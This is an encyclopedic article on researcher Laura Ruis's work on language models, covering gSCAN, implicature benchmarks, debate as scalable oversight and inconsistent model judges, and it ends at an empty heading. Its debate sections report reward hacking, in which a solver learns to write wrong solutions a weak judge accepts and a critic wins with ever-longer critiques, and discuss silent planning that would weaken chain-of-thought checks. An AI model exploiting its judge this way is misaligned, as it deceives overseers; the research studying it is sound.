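# Laura Ruis: Career and Research on Language Models

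## Career from Amsterdam to MIT

Laura Ruis is an artificial intelligence researcher who studies how language models generalise, meaning how far they can apply what they learn from their training text to cases it did not contain. She studied at the University of Amsterdam, then took her PhD at University College London (UCL) before moving to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). As of June 2026, her profile listed her as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT with the computer scientist Jacob Andreas.

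A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and that people can then use to answer questions or carry out instructions. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples that developers have chosen. Several of Ruis's papers are essentially about which of these stages gives a model a certain ability.

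While still a student in Amsterdam, Ruis led the work on gSCAN, a test of whether neural networks can follow instructions that combine familiar words in new ways. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) describes the test. At UCL she led a study of implicature, the meaning a speaker conveys without stating it, which appeared as *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022). Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the pretraining documents that shape a model's reasoning. She contributed to, but did not lead, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues). In that experiment, a less informed judge chooses between two models that argue for opposite answers.

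### Amsterdam and the internships

In an older profile, reproduced in upcarta's *Laura Ruis*, Ruis wrote that she had a master's in AI from the University of Amsterdam and had spent time at FAIR (Facebook AI Research), Google and New York University (NYU). Two papers from 2020, both listing her University of Amsterdam student address, show what she did at FAIR and Google.

Ruis worked on gSCAN as an intern at FAIR, according to a footnote in the paper. Her co-authors Marco Baroni, Diane Bouchacourt and Brenden Lake were also at FAIR, though Lake, the last-named author, had a post at NYU as well. Her other co-author, Andreas, was already at MIT, so Ruis had published with her later postdoctoral host before she began her PhD. One of the two methods the team tested was Andreas's own.

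Her Google internship led to *Insertion-Deletion Transformer* (Ruis, Proskurnia and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a new way for a neural network to generate text. Most such networks produce text from left to right, one token at a time (a token is a word, a part of a word or a single character). An earlier design, the Insertion Transformer, instead starts from an empty or partial draft and inserts tokens at any position, several at once. In the best case, a sequence of *n* tokens takes about log₂ *n* rounds, or about ten rounds for a thousand tokens. However, the Insertion Transformer cannot remove a token it inserted by mistake.

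The remedy was to add a second model that deletes tokens. The system alternates between the two models. The insertion model assigns a probability *p*(*c*, *l* | *y*) to placing token *c* at location *l* in the current draft *y*. The deletion model then assigns each token in the enlarged draft a probability of being removed. In one example from the paper, the task was to shift each letter in a run of the alphabet ten places along, so that "e f g h i j k l m" becomes "o p q r s t u v w". The draft so far held only p, v and w. The insertion model added o, q, r and two copies of u, and the deletion model removed the extra u. A later round could add the missing s and t.

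The method is distinctive in how it trains the deletion model. At each training step, the program picks a random point in the writing process, gives the insertion model part of the correct answer, lets it insert its most probable tokens, and passes the result to the deletion model to correct. The deletion model therefore trains on mistakes the insertion model actually makes at that stage of its own training, rather than on invented errors. If the insertion model becomes too good or inserts nothing, the deletion model has nothing to learn from, so Ruis and her co-authors added an option that sometimes hides the correct tokens from the insertion model, forcing it to make its most probable wrong choice. The option did not improve scores on their tasks.

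They tested the system on two artificial translation tasks and scored it with BLEU, which measures how much an output overlaps with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Training examples | Insertion only | Insertion and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting a run of the alphabet | 1,000 | 70.15 | 91.49 |
| Caesar's cipher (shifting letters in any order) | 100,000 | 35.55 | 37.57 |

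The first gain is large, but Ruis and her colleagues thought the task should be trivial for a strong network. On the cipher, which has longer and more varied sequences, deletion adds two points, and the result is still poor for a puzzle that one fixed rule solves completely. The team called the work a proof of concept and left real translation, paraphrase and change of style for later. Another group had proposed a similar system, the Levenshtein Transformer, at about the same time. It learns its edits from an expert procedure and needs an extra step to predict how many tokens to insert. Ruis and her co-authors argued that their system was simpler, but their tables compare it only with the insertion-only model.

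Her later papers do not use this architecture, but they still use small, artificial tasks in which a rule determines the right answer. The first example is gSCAN.

### London and Cohere

Ruis began her PhD in 2021 under Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette at the UCL DARK (Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge) Lab. DARK is a reinforcement learning group, which studies agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. Its members are mostly interested in open-ended environments, where new situations keep arising, no reliable reward exists, and an agent may have to set its own exercises and draw on outside knowledge or language. Ruis's papers on language models belong to the part of this research that concerns language. Rocktäschel heads the lab and also leads the Open-Endedness team at Google DeepMind, according to the speaker's biography in Imperial College London's *I-X Seminar*.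 Grefenstette is an honorary professor at UCL.

Many of her co-authors in these years were fellow students. Akbir Khan, who started the same year, worked with her on implicature, then led the debate paper and went on to Anthropic. Robert Kirk, who was a year ahead, worked on the study of pretraining documents and moved to the UK's AI Security Institute.

Some profiles of DARK's leaders now name a "BOLD Lab" because DARK has merged into the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab. BOLD combines DARK with four other groups (FLAIR, WhiRL, AIRL and LASP) from Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches*. In June 2026 it won a share of £60 million in public money, which the university's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) describes as funding for two labs over six years.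 Jakob Foerster of Oxford directs BOLD, and Rocktäschel is one of its leaders. Ruis was publishing from MIT by June 2026, so her doctoral work belongs to DARK.

She also did a research internship at Cohere, a company that develops language models, and worked there part time. She had already co-written the implicature paper with Sara Hooker of Cohere for AI, and the team had tested Cohere's models among others. For the pretraining study, Ruis and colleagues estimated what a document contributed to an answer. This required access to the internal workings of two of Cohere's Command R models and a sample of their training text, neither of which is available through an ordinary chat interface.

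### Honours

At least three of her papers have received distinctions from the large machine learning conferences, one an award and the others lesser honors. The debate paper, by Khan and colleagues, won a Best Paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024, one of several announced in Vienna that July (AIhub, *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners*, 2024). The whole team shares the award, and ICML lists Ruis fourth of ten authors.

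The implicature paper, on which she is first author, was a "spotlight" at the 2023 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The organisers give this label to a minority of accepted papers. It ranks above ordinary acceptance and below an award.

The gSCAN paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2020. The bibliography page *Laura Ruis* lists at least 11 papers from 2020 to 2025. These include the study of pretraining documents, at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, and *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, on the use of language models to grade other models, at ICML in 2025. The ICML paper was also a spotlight.

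### MIT

Ruis's papers from early 2026 reflect her move to the United States. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), first posted in February, lists her affiliation as MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). The paper is about changing a model's behaviour by editing its training data. Ruis is the last of five authors, and the middle three are Kirk, Grefenstette and Foerster, so her London and Oxford connections continued after the move.

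Andreas's group at MIT, called "Lingo", is small. In MIT's *Advising statement* he counts eight PhD students and three postdocs, some of whom he advises jointly, and expects the number of postdocs to settle between zero and two. Most members work on language models: how they function, how people can teach them, and how to train them to detect gaps in their knowledge. Andreas values insight in a paper more than a better score, and the group generally avoids problems with established leaderboards. That suits Ruis, who mostly tests models to find out why they succeed or fail.

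*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, April 2026), for example, investigates how many steps of planning a language model can work out without writing any of them down. Yi Xu of the University of Cambridge is first author, and a note credits Ruis and Philipp Jettkant of Imperial College London with equal contributions. The question matters for safety because many models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, which people can read to check what a model is doing. If a model can do long reasoning internally, that check becomes much weaker.

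The test is a puzzle on a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length run out from a central point. The model is told which branch end is the target and has to name the first point on the path from the centre to it. Because all branches look alike near the centre, the model has to trace the connections between the target and the centre, which takes more steps when the branches are longer. Training gives feedback only on whether the final answer is right, and each model trains on a single branch length, so it cannot learn from easier cases first.

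A tiny network the team trained from scratch managed three steps. Fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and of Qwen3-32B, a model with openly available weights, reached five. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off and a few worked examples in the prompt, reached seven. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so seven is a lower bound for that model. Even a small but detectable improvement over guessing counted as reaching a depth, so the bar was fairly low.

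Language models trained directly on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never got beyond guessing, but models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some with up to eight steps. Models could evidently carry out longer plans than they could discover in training. When the team let a model write out its steps, the model learned to solve twenty-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

Xu and colleagues take this as some support for reading chains of thought, since a model that cannot find a long plan silently has to put it into words or be taught it. The support is limited because the puzzle tests one narrow kind of planning, and earlier work by Saparov and colleagues had trained even small networks to plan 15 or more steps silently by mixing short puzzles with long ones. The ceiling therefore depends on training, and developers may well raise it by including easier cases.

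## Tests of new combinations and implied meaning

Ruis's two benchmarks, gSCAN and the implicature test, cover different parts of language understanding. In gSCAN, the words and the scene together determine the right answer. It tests systematic generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who knows how to walk, push and walk cautiously has everything needed to push cautiously. The implicature test requires inferring meaning that the words alone don't give. The reply "I wore gloves" to "Did you leave fingerprints?" means "no" only to a listener who knows what gloves do and assumes the speaker is trying to answer.

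### Commands in a grid world

The "g" in gSCAN stands for "grounded". The original SCAN, by Lake and Baroni, is a set of commands that a network must translate into actions. A network that has learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" should translate "jump twice" as two jumps. SCAN has no scene, so a command always has the same translation. By 2020 several specialised networks could handle parts of SCAN, but Ruis and colleagues doubted that these networks had learned to combine meanings in general. Some relied on the fact that swapping one verb for another in SCAN changes only the matching actions.

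The team therefore placed the commands in a small world, a six-by-six grid that holds circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. The network receives a command, such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously", and a description of the grid. It must write out the actions that carry out the command, choosing from walk, push, pull, stay, turn left and turn right. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the target sequence exactly. The training set has more than 300,000 worked examples but leaves out certain combinations, and each test uses one of the missing combinations.

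One test concerns the word "small". In training, a circle of size 2 is the target almost 30,000 times. The command may refer to it as "the green circle", or as "the big circle" when a smaller one is present, but never as "the small circle". In the test, the same circle appears among larger ones and the command describes it as small. A network will pick this circle if it treats "small" as a comparison, but not if it has tied the word to the particular sizes it saw in training.

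The baseline was an ordinary design for its time, with one part to process the command, another to process the grid, and a third to produce the actions one by one. It scored 97.7% on a random test with no new combinations and 35.0% on the small circle. Even 35.0% overstates how well it handled "small". When the command also gave the colour, it scored 53%, but the grid always held two circles of that colour, so a network that ignored "small" would be right about half the time.

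The baseline failed differently when the target lay to the south-west, a direction missing from training. It got none of these right, but it usually gave most weight to the correct grid cell, and in 63% of cases it ended in the correct row or column. It had apparently located the target but could not produce the turns needed to get there. After training on sequences of up to 15 actions, the baseline scored 95% on new sequences within that limit, 19% at 16 actions and 2% on longer sequences overall. It also failed to learn the new adverb "cautiously", which means looking both ways before each step, scoring 0% after one example and under 5% after 50.

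The network did pass one test of new combinations. Large objects are "heavy" and need two pushes or pulls to move one cell. The network had pulled a certain heavy square thousands of times but never pushed it, and it still pushed the square correctly in 92.5% of cases.

The team also tried GECA ("good-enough compositional data augmentation"), Andreas's method for making extra training examples. GECA finds phrases that occur in the same surroundings and swaps them. From "the cat sang", "the wug sang" and "the cat danced", it produces "the wug danced". Accuracy on red squares, which were never a target in training, rose from 24% to 79% because GECA could turn a red circle into a red square in both the command and the grid. GECA did not clearly improve accuracy on any other test, and accuracy on the random test fell to 87.6%. Verbs and adverbs in gSCAN are not interchangeable, so some swaps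 gave the network wrong training examples.

### Later attempts at gSCAN

Other kinds of neural network could handle the small circle. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding*, Gao, Huang and Mooney (2020) had their network represent each object through its relations to the others, which suits a word like "small", and reached 87% on average. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) then reached 99% with a Transformer, the general design behind today's language models. Their network used the command to interpret the grid and vice versa, and its score fell to 43% when they removed this two-way link.

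Qiu and her colleagues' Transformer scored at least 99% on five of the eight tests, but it got nothing right on the new direction or on "cautiously" after one example. It scored 22% on "pull while spinning", a pairing missing from training. In the adverb tests it generally reached the right object but moved in the wrong manner, so seeing the grid was not the main difficulty. Performance on most tests dropped sharply with less than about 40% of the training examples, which is a lot of data for such a small language. In new tests the team wrote with phrases like "a blue square north of a red circle", the two-way link lowered accuracy on an unseen relation, where the full model scored 50% and the version without the link scored 87%.

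Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, addressed the adverbs. They split the network into four modules. The perception module finds the agent and the target, the navigation module plans a route, and the interaction module works out the pushes or pulls. The transformation module then rewrites the whole plan to suit the adverb. They trained each module separately, with correct inputs and answers.

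They also added 150 invented adverbs to the original four. Each adverb is a set of rewriting rules. The rule for "cautiously" replaces every "walk" with "turn left, turn right, turn right, turn left, walk", and other rules make the agent spin or take a detour. The scores below are percentages of exact matches.

| Test | Baseline (2020) | GECA | Qiu and colleagues | Ruis and Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
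| Random | 97.69 | 87.60 | 99.95 | 96.34 |
| Red square as target | 23.51 | 78.77 | 99.25 | 32.09 |
| Small circle | 35.02 | 33.19 | 99.02 | 49.34 |
| Target to the south-west | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Cautiously" from five examples | 0.47 | not tested | not tested | 80.04 |
| "Pull while spinning" | 22.70 | 11.83 | 22.16 | 76.84 |

The adverb scores were far above the best earlier results, which were about 10% and 34%. For "cautiously", the extra adverbs alone took an undivided network to 76%. For "pull while spinning", modules alone and extra adverbs alone each reached only about 25%. Only the combination worked, and its results varied greatly between training runs. The extra data also made the undivided network worse on four of the other five tests, whereas the modular design could confine the new adverbs to the one module that needed them.

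A further experiment makes the gains look less like systematic generalisation. Ruis and Lake added a single invented adverb that was nearly the mirror image of "cautiously", with the agent looking right first and then left. That one adverb accounted for almost all the improvement on "cautiously", while a large set of adverbs that excluded similar ones barely helped. They suspected that the network was copying from the most similar case in its training data, and concluded that the kind of training data mattered more than the amount. Ruis later returned to this question with full-size language models. People had also divided up the task and written the rules for the new adverbs, which is help a learner would not normally get. Ruis and Lake acknowledged that the extra data gave their method an advantage, and left replacing the hand-written rules to future work.

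### Yes or no, by implication

Implicature, unlike gSCAN, has no fixed rule that can always check the answer. In his classic 1975 account, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation cooperate and expect each other to follow maxims such as "be relevant". Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, illustrate implicature with someone who is invited to dinner and replies, "I have an exam tomorrow." Taken literally, the reply does not answer the invitation, but the listener assumes it is relevant and infers that the answer is no.

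The idea of testing language models on this came from Grefenstette, and Ruis worked it up into a project. Its 600 test items come from a collection by Elizabeth Jasmi George and Radhika Mamidi. Each is a question and an indirect reply that implies yes or no. The program gives the model a sentence that reports the exchange and breaks off after "which means". It then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible endings. For the gloves example, the model passes if

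*p*("no" | exchange) > *p*("yes" | exchange).

Random guessing would score 50%. The model does not have to write anything, so long-winded answers cannot lower its score. The team used six wordings of the prompt because models can be sensitive to phrasing.

People averaged 86.2%. In the first version of the paper, from October 2022, the best model without examples in the prompt scored 72%. It was a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best models from the other groups scored between 53% and 63%. Larger models often did no better than smaller ones. For example, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 slightly beat the 175-billion-parameter version. With 30 worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 reached 80.6%.

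Ruis and colleagues also sorted some of the items by hand. In one, a person who is asked "You know all these people?" replies "Some," and the word more or less settles the answer. In another, the question is "Want to stay for a nightcap?" and the reply is "I've gotta get up early." To understand this reply, the listener needs to know that someone who has to get up early may not want to stay for a late drink. On items that depend on context in this way, people scored 83.2% and InstructGPT 59.7%, a gap of 23.5 points. With 30 examples, text-davinci-002 reduced the gap to 8.8 points. Only 88 items were of this kind, so the smaller gap amounts to about eight exchanges and is easier to attribute to chance than the larger one.

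### The change of title

The first version was titled *Large language models are not zero-shot communicators*, where "zero-shot" means without worked examples. In a blog post of the same name, Ruis, Khan and colleagues gave the example of a user asking InstructGPT, "Have you seen my phone?" The model answered that it had, which was fluent but missed the point of the question.

Ruis discussed the study at NeurIPS in a 28-minute interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Large language models are not zero-shot communicators* (2022), released on 6 December, days after ChatGPT launched. In a Reddit discussion that the user mrx-ai started soon afterwards, many people objected to the paper's title because they had tried the gloves question on current models and got the right answer. One of the paper's authors, writing as "leliner", replied that OpenAI's models could already answer the examples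 in the abstract when the paper appeared. The paper's claim was about 600 items, so a few correct answers were not evidence against it. Grefenstette compared the critics to someone who shouts "heads" at a coin, gets heads twice in three flips and decides that coins understand English. One commenter tried five items from the paper on ChatGPT, which got three right, but random guessing would do at least that well half the time.

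Other commenters argued, more convincingly, that working out an implicature is reasoning (gloves cover the fingers, so the wearer leaves no prints), and that the team should have let the models write out their steps. Grefenstette answered that people resolve new implicatures in nearly every conversation without such help, and that this was the ability worth measuring. His reply is fair if the aim is to compare models with people, but it leaves open how well a model could do if it wrote out its steps.

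The NeurIPS 2023 version had a different main finding, reflected in its new title, *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*. In 2022 the team saw that OpenAI's fine-tuned models stood out, but they could not test an explanation because OpenAI had not disclosed its method and they had no similar models from elsewhere. The later version covers 17 models in four groups: base models, which have only been pretrained; models fine-tuned on dialogue; models fine-tuned on existing benchmark tasks recast as instructions; and models fine-tuned with a natural instruction for each example, including some from both OpenAI and Cohere. Ruis and colleagues found that the last group did much better than the other three, which stayed close to chance. GPT-4, the strongest model, matched the average person under some conditions.

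"Goldilocks" presumably refers to a kind of fine-tuning that is just right. The comparison cannot prove that the fine-tuning was the cause, since commercial models also differ in size, pretraining text and other ways. A more direct approach is to change the training and measure the effect. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues fine-tuned models on a dataset they built, which adds written-out reasoning to correct and incorrect interpretations.

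### Results since 2025

The scores from 2022 and 2023 are out of date. Korde and Resnik reran the test on newer models in 2025, asking for a written answer instead of comparing probabilities. GPT-4 scored 86.1% without examples, the same level as people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85.6%, or 89.0% with five examples. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, scored 84.2%.

Korde and Resnik also found problems with the test. Three of the original prompts began "Finish the following text:", and Cohere's Command R+ almost never answered these with a yes or a no, scoring about 1%. When they added "with yes or no" to the instruction, it scored about 79%. Some low scores on written answers may therefore come from misunderstanding the format rather than missing the implicature. This is less likely to have affected the 2022 results, because they came from comparing probabilities.

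Some of the labels are doubtful too. One item asks whether a family has found another school for the children, and the reply "We're still shopping around" is labelled yes. Other replies are direct answers with nothing implied. Many items come from film scripts, which models may have seen in pretraining. With errors like these in the labels, a score a few points above or below the human 86% means very little, and the test can no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

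Newer tests still find a gap between people and models, on much the same kind of implicature. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) separates scalar implicatures, such as "some" implying "not all", from conversational ones, like the nightcap reply. Gemma 3 matched the perfect human score on scalar implicatures. On conversational items written for the study, people scored 91% and the best model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81%. On items from real use, people scored 78% and the best model scored 60%.

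The same study includes a control that Ruis's test lacked, in which the researchers removed the speaker's remark before questioning the models. Two models still got every "some" item right. They could evidently guess the intended answer from what is usually true, so a perfect score on those items is weak evidence that a model has interpreted anything. The original yes-or-no items may have the same weakness, since a model could guess the answer from the question alone.

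Giving models time to think, as the Reddit critics had asked, has mixed effects. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking before answering makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" more literally, so that "some" is compatible with "all". Claude Opus 4.8, however, moved slightly towards the implied meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to do the same, but much of the change was a greater tendency to say yes, and it reversed when the researchers flipped the question. More structured deliberation can help. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026), researchers built systems around GPT-4o that generate alternative meanings and expressions and weigh them against each other. Several of these systems outperformed people in every condition except quantity.

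Most of these tests leave out the social situation. *CEI* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for usually omitting how the speakers are related and who has power over whom. The criticism applies to the 2022 test, which identifies its speakers only as Esther and Juan. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) keep the wording of a question fixed and change the situation around it, so that the meaning cannot be inferred from the words alone. They found that language models were still unreliable when the right reading depended on combining social and contextual cues.

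## Debate as a way to check stronger models

In gSCAN and the implicature test, the researchers already had the right answers to mark a model against. Training a model on human feedback also depends on people who can recognise a good answer. This stops working once a model takes on questions that its supervisors can't answer. Scalable oversight covers methods for people or weaker models to check the work of more knowledgeable or capable models.

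In debate, two models argue against each other in front of a less informed judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018. The judge doesn't have to find the flaws in an argument alone, because each debater gains by pointing out the flaws in the other's. The proposal assumes that the truth is easier to defend in a debate than a lie.

Khan and colleagues tested this with language models in the paper that won the ICML award. John Hughes ran the experiments with model judges and Dan Valentine ran those with people. Both share equal credit with Khan in the paper. Ruis was one of six advisers on the research and led the writing.

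### Two experts and a judge

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The team used its science-fiction stories, which are typically about 7,000 tokens long, and kept only hard questions that careful readers all answered correctly. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the best wrong one.

Both debaters can read the story, but the judge can't. Each debater receives one answer to defend. In each of three rounds, the debaters write at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. Each argument can be up to 150 words, so the whole transcript is at most 900 words. Debaters can quote from the story, and a tool marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly. The judge has instructions to trust only verified quotations, and picks an answer at the end.

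The team compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. Consultants could write 300 words per round, so the judge had as much to read as in a debate. The table gives the percentage of questions judges answered correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
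|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| The full story | 92.5 | 89 (from an earlier study) |

The human results come from 953 judgements by 21 people. Most of the errors in consultancy occurred when the consultant was defending the wrong answer, since nobody was there to contradict them. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy, which surprised the team. When people got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations.

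Human judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. In debates where the judge could not ask questions, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were correct. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for closer checking. This would be harder with model judges, which were consistently overconfident.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

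A method for overseeing stronger models has to keep working as those models become more persuasive. Khan and his co-authors made their debaters more persuasive without retraining them. A debater wrote several versions of each argument, up to 32 in some tests, and another model chose the version most likely to convince the judge. Like the judge, this model couldn't read the story.

Twenty debaters, built from four language models, then played a tournament. The team gave each one an Elo rating, the system that chess uses. For two debaters with ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the predicted share of debates that the first one wins is

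*P*(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A debater rated 100 points above an opponent should win 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25), or 64%, of their debates. Opponents swapped sides on every question, so neither gained from having the easier answer to defend. The ratings depend only on the judge's choices, so developers could calculate them even for questions that nobody knows how to answer.

The team used the answer key to rate debaters separately on defending right and wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the advantage determines how often the judge is right, so more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. Under the rating formula, an accuracy of 76% corresponds to a lead of about 200 points for the correct side.

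More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Choosing the most convincing arguments helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Khan and colleagues suggested that this was because fine-tuning had already made the models good at defending correct answers but bad at defending incorrect ones, which left more room to improve at defending incorrect ones.

### How far the result reaches

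The gap between debate and consultancy is large, but in this study the experts' only advantage over the judge, who was otherwise about as capable, was access to the story. Quotations can help a judge who lacks the text, but they may not help one who can't follow the reasoning, as with a difficult proof.

In a further test, model judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote, and best when debaters could only quote, which suggests the quotations were especially important. The debaters' own arguments, on balance, helped the wrong side. The team kept them because people find a debate with arguments more natural to read. The two-answer format also helped the judge, since one answer was always correct. With an open question, both debaters could be wrong.

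Khan and his co-authors acknowledged that future models may be better at reasoning and not just better informed. They also noted that their debaters had been trained to favour honesty, so the results may not carry over to models that set out to deceive. They accepted that a debater could invent a different story if there were no way to verify quotations, and argued that useful debates should rest on evidence the judge can check, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. This seems right, but it limits debate to subjects where somebody can build a tool to check the evidence.

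### Other tasks and stronger models

Debate had helped less when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and co-authors found small gains or none in this setting. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which it does help. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In their version of consultancy, the model defended its own solution, which is a fairer comparison than making a consultant defend an answer it would not have given.

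Debate improved the judge's score in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. With Claude Opus 4.6 debating and Opus 4.5 judging, for example, it added 15.7 points on logic puzzles, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The other two pairings met neither condition, so these five cases can't show which matters more. Adding rebuttals to a single critique made no measurable difference. Model judges in the story experiment had also done best after one or two rounds.

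Debate also helped people when there was no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose between two statements on subjects they were unlikely to know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Many participants started with a mistaken belief. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve accuracy. The increase from debate is substantial, but 57.6% is only a little better than guessing and well below the 88% in the story experiment.

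Model judges in the same study had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also tried groups of judges. Weighted voting raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no group method significantly improved the accuracy of models.

A larger difference in ability makes oversight harder. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled a chain in which trusted models oversee stronger ones, which then become the trusted models for the next step. At a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games. Under the ordinary Elo formula, the stronger player would win 91% of games at that gap. Success rates fell further when the overseen systems were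 stronger.

Khan and colleagues had also suggested that training models to win debates might make them more truthful. Their own experiments mostly selected persuasive arguments, which tests a judge much less severely than long training does. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran such training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions without an answer key. When the judge worked alone, the solver gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in how it is scored.

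In the debate version, a critic tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. The same model played both solver and critic. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that went to it, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training with the answer key. The gain is small, but accuracy with debate stayed near its peak as training went on, while accuracy without debate declined. This stability is useful because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

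In early debate training runs with no word limit, the critic hacked its reward by writing longer and longer critiques, which won almost every time because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Khan's team had limited its debaters' arguments to the same length, partly for the same reason. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it in some way. However, a word limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a difficult point. The results support the 2024 suggestion, at least for mathematics, but they also show that debate training depends heavily on the judge.

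### Judges with circular preferences

Ruis studied the reliability of model judges more directly in work on leaderboards. Many leaderboards use one language model to compare the answers of others, because human ratings are expensive. AlpacaEval, for example, compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, and ranks the models by how often the judge prefers them. This assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu et al., 2025), on which Ruis is the second of four authors, tests this assumption.

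If a judge prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A, the choice of baseline determines which model ranks first. When B is the baseline, A ranks first because it is the only model that beats B. For the same reason, B ranks first when C is the baseline, and C ranks first when A is.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4% and 8% of instructions produced inconsistent preferences of this kind, depending on which three models the team compared. The rate was highest when the models were close in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was above 20% throughout. Part of the cause was position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. But GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were sometimes circular even when the order of the answers did not affect its choices. The team thought the judge might be applying different criteria to different pairs.

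Complete circles disappeared when the team averaged over all the instructions, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Differences of this size were enough to change the leaderboard. When Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models had the same rank every time.

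To address this, they ran a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This method, essentially the Elo formula on a different scale, gives each participant a single strength score that best accounts for all the results together. They measured success by rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes. Correcting for the length of answers made a much bigger difference than the tournament. The correction alone had raised AlpacaEval's correlation from 81.4% to 95.0%, while the tournament alone raised it to 85.4%. Using both raised it to 96.4%.

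Round-robin tournaments require many pairings, so the team also designed Swim, which reduces the number by matching a new model against opponents of similar strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes about five pairings with Swim instead of 19, and the rankings were almost as good. Both methods spread the judge's inconsistencies over many opponents, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single baseline, but they don't make the judge more consistent.

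Changes to the judge's instructions helped little. A checklist slightly reduced circular preferences, while asking the judge to reason step by step increased them, even though it reduced position bias. *ELSPR* (2025) builds on these findings by proposing to remove inconsistent preferences from the data used to train judges. The original study covers only two judges, both now old, so its percentages may not apply to current models. Circular preferences could still affect debate. They can't occur with only two answers, but a judge that compares three or more in pairs might have no consistent winner to choose.

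### The January 2025 interview

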